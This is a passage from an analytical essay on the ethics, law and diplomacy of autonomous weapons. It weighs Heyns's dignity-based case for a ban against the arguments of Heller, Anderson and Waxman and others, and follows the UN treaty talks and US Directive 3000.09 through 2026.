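Heyns accepted that his ban might lead to more deaths. He argued that human rights law prohibits torture even where it might save people, and limits mass surveillance for similar reasons. The comparison is not entirely fair, because torture plainly does something terrible to its victim that other methods of questioning do not, whereas it is disputed whether a robot does anything worse to a soldier than an ordinary missile does.

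The ban would also have covered fewer weapons than it seems. Heyns thought people might keep meaningful control merely by programming a weapon, if they had a real opportunity to override it. One example was a weapon that enters a building to kill a military commander whom a person has already selected. He was inclined to accept it because it would strike soon after launch and in a confined space, but he would have given it up if the risk of misuse elsewhere was too high. He added that when an army sends a weapon into an area without civilians, the person who chose the area has made the important decision. Some of the weapons Schmitt and Thurnher defended would probably have passed his test.

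### Artillery, bombs and mines

A common objection to the dignity argument is that a missile kills in the same way whoever or whatever launches it. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher criticised the reliance on dignity in the 2016 book that contains Heyns's chapter. Amanda Sharkey (2018), who writes about robot ethics, was more sympathetic. She thought autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways but are not unique in this, so she advised their opponents not to rely on dignity alone.

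If an attack violates dignity because the victim cannot appeal to a human being, then most shelling and bombing violate it too. A gunner who fires at a map reference ten miles away cannot see a white flag or hear a plea for mercy. Heyns conceded that people under attack in modern war often have no real chance to appeal to anyone. He replied that the hope of doing so had not completely disappeared, which seems a weak reason to ban autonomous weapons and allow artillery.

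His argument about time is stronger. Whoever orders the shelling decides to hit a particular place now, knowing roughly what is there, but a soldier who lays a mine does not know who will step on it, or when. The argument therefore counts against mines as well, and Heyns accepted this in 2013, when he gave the lack of a human decision as one reason states had banned landmines.

Heller pointed to other precedents, including the CAPTOR, a naval mine that releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine, and "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot into an area without knowing who is there. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) replied that the newer weapons would choose targets by much broader criteria, and that a soldier who fires blindly still understands what it means to kill someone.

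An officer who launches an autonomous weapon also decides to use lethal force. The officer differs from a soldier who fires a weapon mainly in deciding earlier and knowing less about the target, and these differences are matters of degree. An autonomous weapon that strikes a chosen trench within ten minutes is much like a shell, while one that searches a province for targets for a week is more like a minefield.

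### Heller and his critics

Heller accused opponents of autonomous weapons of comparing the machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks clearly and feels no anger. Like Arkin, he thought that machines would eventually obey the laws of war better than real soldiers do. In *Revised Version of My Killer Robots Article* (2023), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, he added that programmers and operators are far more likely than soldiers to decide rationally because they decide earlier. Heyns objected to autonomous weapons partly because people would decide before the emergency arose, but Heller considered this an advantage of the weapons.

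Schwarz and Renic objected that a machine would take over a role that law and morality assume belongs to someone who understands what a death is. They denied that critics think soldiers are good, and they did not regard a lack of emotion as an advantage. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), they had already warned about the moral dangers of systematic killing.

They also questioned Heller's evidence. He had cited one company's claim of 94.78 per cent accuracy in recognising objects and another's claim of nearly 95 per cent in detecting weapons. The second figure came from a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels.

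Heller replied in May 2025 with *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, in which he accepted the warning about company claims. He wrote that his argument required only that a weapon obey the law at least as well as soldiers would in the same situation, and that the state wanting to use it must show that it does. Weapons might take decades to meet that standard for fighting in dense cities, or might never meet it. He would join the campaign against autonomous weapons if they never met the standard at all, but he could not see a moral objection to them if they killed fewer civilians. He also thought that sparing lawful targets was more likely to make war worse than humane.

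Bo had argued that people and machines increasingly choose targets together. He replied to her that people should stay in the loop when the machine is unreliable and leave it when the machine can be trusted, but he did not address her argument about criminal responsibility.

Heller complained that evidence could disprove his view but not his critics'. This is a weak objection to a moral principle, since casualty figures could not disprove the principle that torture is wrong either. He made a better point when he asked what his critics would say if machines did save lives. Schwarz and Renic mostly argued that this was unlikely. Heyns had answered the question in 2017, saying he would still ban weapons that left people without meaningful control.

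### An invented case

Suppose an army uses armed drones to patrol a rural front. In a year they kill 12 civilians by mistake, while soldiers doing the same job had killed 20. One morning a commander sends a drone to search a large district for twelve hours. At ten o'clock it mistakes a farmer carrying a pipe for a man with a rocket launcher, and kills him. At four it kills an enemy rifleman in uniform who is sitting on a wall, smoking.

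Nobody meant to kill the farmer, so if the drone had passed proper tests and the commander had no reason to expect the mistake, probably nobody has committed a war crime. A soldier who honestly made the same mistake would not have committed one either, so Heller would see no new gap. Bo would examine what happened before the killing. Perhaps the testers never showed the software a man with a pipe, or another drone had made the same error and somebody ignored the report. The recordings that Heyns wanted would help investigators find out. It is hard to call the result impunity if the army investigates openly, compensates the family and corrects the software, but the word seems fair if the army keeps the footage secret.

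The accountability argument does not apply to the rifleman, because killing him was lawful. Anderson, Waxman and Heller would see nothing wrong with his death. Heyns probably would, because nobody decided to kill this man. The commander had approved a type of target, across a large area, for most of a day. A sniper might have let the rifleman finish his cigarette, though many would not. The rifleman would also have died if the commander had picked out his position and the drone had struck it five minutes later, but Heyns might well have accepted that attack.

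Heyns would have the most trouble answering for the eight civilians who survived the year because the army used drones. Shorter searches over smaller areas might save most of them and still leave people in control, in which case his ban would lead to few extra deaths. If not, he would answer that everyone, including those eight, leads a less dignified life in a world where machines decide whom to kill. He gave no way to weigh that loss of dignity against eight lives a year, and people who do not already feel it as a loss have little reason to accept those deaths to prevent it.

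## Whether a ban or a pause could work, and what states have done

One could accept all of Heyns's moral objections and still doubt that a treaty would do any good. Anderson and Waxman made the practical case against a treaty in their April 2013 essay and thought it mattered more than the debate over principles.

### The case against a treaty

They expected autonomy to arrive in small steps. One of their examples is a scout robot that accompanies infantry in a town. The first version points out enemy weapons, and a soldier decides whether to fire. The next fires unless the soldier vetoes the attack. A later one fires by itself but needs permission when the predicted harm to civilians is too high. Negotiators would have no obvious place to draw a line between these versions. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous may also depend less on its design than on what its operators have the time and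 training to do.

Heyns agreed that "bright lines are difficult to find", since the same robot can defuse a bomb or carry a gun. He cited experts who favored regulating how armies use the technology rather than the technology itself. Such a treaty could, for example, limit how long a weapon may search for targets. It would still have to define when a person has made the decision to attack, but it would not have to classify every machine.

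Anderson and Waxman also predicted that the states most likely to build autonomous weapons would not accept a ban. An unlawful weapon is easier to make than a lawful one, because a robot that shoots at whatever is firing does not need to recognise civilians. Careless states would still have these weapons after careful ones gave them up. Even states that signed would be tempted to cheat, and cheating would be hard to detect because the underlying technology has civilian uses.

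The historical evidence for this prediction is mixed. The two professors acknowledged that the ban on poison gas had held fairly well, and that many people considered the 1997 landmine treaty a success. But early prohibitions on submarines and military aircraft had eroded, because armies tend to adopt any weapon that gives a large advantage. A ban can hold even when the banned weapon has civilian uses, as the poison gas ban did despite chlorine's many uses. Military usefulness is a bigger obstacle to a ban than civilian use, and autonomous weapons look very useful to armies.

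Their last objection was that a ban might lead to more civilian deaths. If states prohibited even research, nobody would find out how many people the weapons could have saved. Schmitt and Thurnher likewise warned that a ban could leave commanders with lawful weapons that do more harm. This argument depends on evidence that machines would do better, which is still thin. It is also weaker against a treaty that only restricts the weapons. Anderson and Waxman expected responsible states to start with hard rules, such as forbidding a weapon to fire if it detects any person within a set distance of the target, and a treaty could require the same.

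### Whether a pause escapes these objections

Schmitt's objection that a ban is premature has less force against a pause, which would only delay the benefits of autonomous weapons and would give governments time to learn more. The other objections still apply. Each government would have to decide which of its programmes to stop, and outsiders would struggle to check whether it had stopped them, especially where engineers test software in simulation. It would also have no promise that its rivals would stop. But it could end its own moratorium if a rival pulled ahead, which would make starting one less risky.

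Another problem is that Heyns's moratorium would cover testing, and much of the "considerable proof" he demanded before anyone deployed these weapons would have to come from tests. A government that followed his terms literally could not gather that evidence. Anderson and Waxman considered it "indispensable" for military lawyers to be able to test each system and learn what it can and cannot do.

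Governments could avoid this by allowing tests on empty ranges and suspending only deployment and use. But by the time the pause ended, the weapons would be finished and paid for and their makers would be lobbying to sell them, which is what Heyns was trying to prevent.

The pause might also have been long. States still have not agreed on the framework that was to end it, so a government that paused in 2013 would still be waiting more than 13 years later.

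### Acting early, with or without a pause

Heyns thought these drawbacks were worth accepting because control becomes harder once a technology and its backers are established. He added that forecasts can be self-fulfilling, since governments invest in the weapons they expect to need. He also worried about "technology creep", in which small changes lead to something dangerous almost unnoticed.

Anderson and Waxman also observed that weapons become autonomous in small steps, but they drew the opposite conclusion and for this reason opposed waiting. If there is no single moment at which a weapon becomes autonomous, they reasoned, lawyers should work alongside the engineers at every step. A legal review that begins after the design is complete and the money spent risks becoming "a matter of justification at the back end".

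They proposed that the United States spread its own standards abroad by publishing as much about them as secrecy allowed, sharing test results with allies and inviting other governments to compare practices. Independent experts could draft guidance, as a group commissioned by a NATO-affiliated centre had done for cyberwarfare in the *Tallinn Manual*. The standards might eventually become the basis for export controls.

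They cited Pentagon lawyers' rejection of blinding lasers in the 1990s as evidence that internal reviews can stop a weapon. The example is awkward for opponents of treaties, because states also banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had begun using them widely. Reviews and a treaty can evidently work together, at least for a weapon that armies can easily do without.

### Whether safer war means more war

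Heyns also worried that robots, however accurate, could make states more willing to go to war. People are reluctant to fight partly because they do not want to die, lose relatives or kill anyone, and robots would weaken all three restraints for the side that has them. The public might lose interest, and leaders might come to treat the use of force as a question of money and diplomacy. Advocates of unmanned weapons often compare them with sending troops, but Heyns pointed out that if voters would not support an invasion, the alternative to using robots may be to use no force at all.

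Anderson and Waxman called this argument "morally and practically misconceived". They wrote that withholding protection from soldiers and civilians to make leaders hesitate to fight amounts to holding those people hostage. The same reasoning would count against any technology that makes war less deadly. They added that force is sometimes needed to stop aggression or atrocities, and that how often countries fight depends far more on politics and diplomacy than on the choice of weapons.

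Heyns had anticipated the comparison with other technologies. He replied that reducing the risks of war is different from removing them entirely for one side, which he thought would be closer to one-sided killing. That may be true of a rich state attacking people who have no such weapons, but it does not describe the war in Ukraine, where both sides have autonomous weapons and have lost very large numbers of soldiers.

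Heyns's better reply was that total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people. If robots halved the deaths in an average war but made wars three times as common, total deaths would rise by half. The charge of hostage-taking is not really an answer to this, because the additional wars would endanger people too. But neither Heyns nor Anderson and Waxman had evidence about whether wars would become more common.

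### The talks from 2013 to 2026

When the Human Rights Council debated Heyns's report on 30 May 2013, Pakistan called for a ban, and Britain was the only state to oppose both a ban and a moratorium. The Council did not adopt the moratorium. Later that year governments moved the discussion to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. The move suited Anderson and Waxman, who had not wanted UN human rights officials in charge of the issue.

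Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held informal meetings from 2014 and set up a formal group of government experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 they agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. The Convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Its most recent protocol, from 2003, covers clearing unexploded munitions.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed rules that avoid some of the difficulties over definitions. The rules would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. Other autonomous weapons would need human supervision, and there would be limits on their types of target and on the area, duration and scale of their use. These rules would probably allow a weapon that hunts tanks in a desert for an hour, but not Wood's drone that searches a headquarters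 for people in uniform.

Most governments have voted for further action in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States supported both. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, but the United States joined Russia in voting against it. The resolutions are not binding and mainly called for reports and further discussion.

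The Convention's Review Conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Beforehand, 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). The group, led by Ireland, wanted experts to spend 25 days in 2027 negotiating a draft. The United States largely preferred to let each state set its own controls under existing law.

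Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how delegates weakened the text. He writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but his account is detailed. A clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the last night, the draft referred only to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions",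 and both were gone by half past three.

States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may or may not be binding, and the experts are to report in 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had hoped for a binding deal in 2026.

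China's position has been less clear. In 2018 it said it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development, and in 2023 it abstained in the General Assembly.

Anderson and Waxman were right that major military powers would resist a treaty, but their prediction was partly self-fulfilling because one of those powers was the United States, which they had advised against a treaty. They were less obviously right about definitions. Tan (2026) noted in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, but the conference failed over whether to negotiate rules at all.

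Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate one outside the Convention, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. Most countries joined the landmine treaty, though the United States, Russia and China did not. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn from it because they fear a Russian attack.

### The American directive

Heyns and his critics praised Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. It forbade developing or fielding certain autonomous weapons unless senior officials approved them. Heyns called this "a form of moratorium" and hoped other states would follow. Anderson and Waxman saw it as a first step in their plan, and liked its requirement to train soldiers to judge when an autonomous weapon is suitable. Their reading fits the directive better, because a rule that lets officials approve a weapon is closer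 to a licensing system than a halt.

The U.S. Department of Defense reissued its directive, *DoDD 3000.09*, in January 2023. An official quoted by DoD ManTech described the update as "a clarification, not a major change", meant partly to make clear which weapons needed senior review. The 2023 directive kept the central requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it also required realistic testing. The word "appropriate" can be interpreted broadly, and the policy does not require a person to approve each attack.

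On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego's office said one aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to ask Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would prevent harm if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quoted Gallego's warning that weaker safeguards risked friendly fire and civilian harm.

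Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put the human-judgement requirement into law. The bill would also make some of the directive's testing rules law, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted that it did not specify what human judgement would involve. Even a vague law would give some protection, since a defence secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute.

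This is a serious problem for Anderson and Waxman's alternative. They wanted American standards to spread to other countries, which requires an American government that wants to keep those standards and explain them. A national moratorium would have had the same weakness.

Heyns was not reassured by what governments said in 2013 about their plans, and events have borne him out. On 2 December 2026, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on plans for a military command devoted to autonomous warfare, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

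### What the critics have said since

Anderson and Waxman repeated their case in 2014 in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written with the Israeli lawyer Daniel Reisner. Anderson still held the same view in 2017. Schmitt gave his view in the title of an August 2015 article, *Regulating Autonomous Weapons Might Be Smarter Than Banning Them*.

Arkin continued to support a pause. In October 2019 he and six other researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a prominent supporter of a ban, published *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*. It proposed a time-limited moratorium on autonomous weapons that target people, with possible exceptions for some types. With a fixed term, the pause would have ended even if diplomatic talks continued, and it would not have covered weapons such as the Harpy, which do not target people. But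 it would have covered development as well as use, making it even harder to find out whether Arkin was right that robots could behave better than soldiers.
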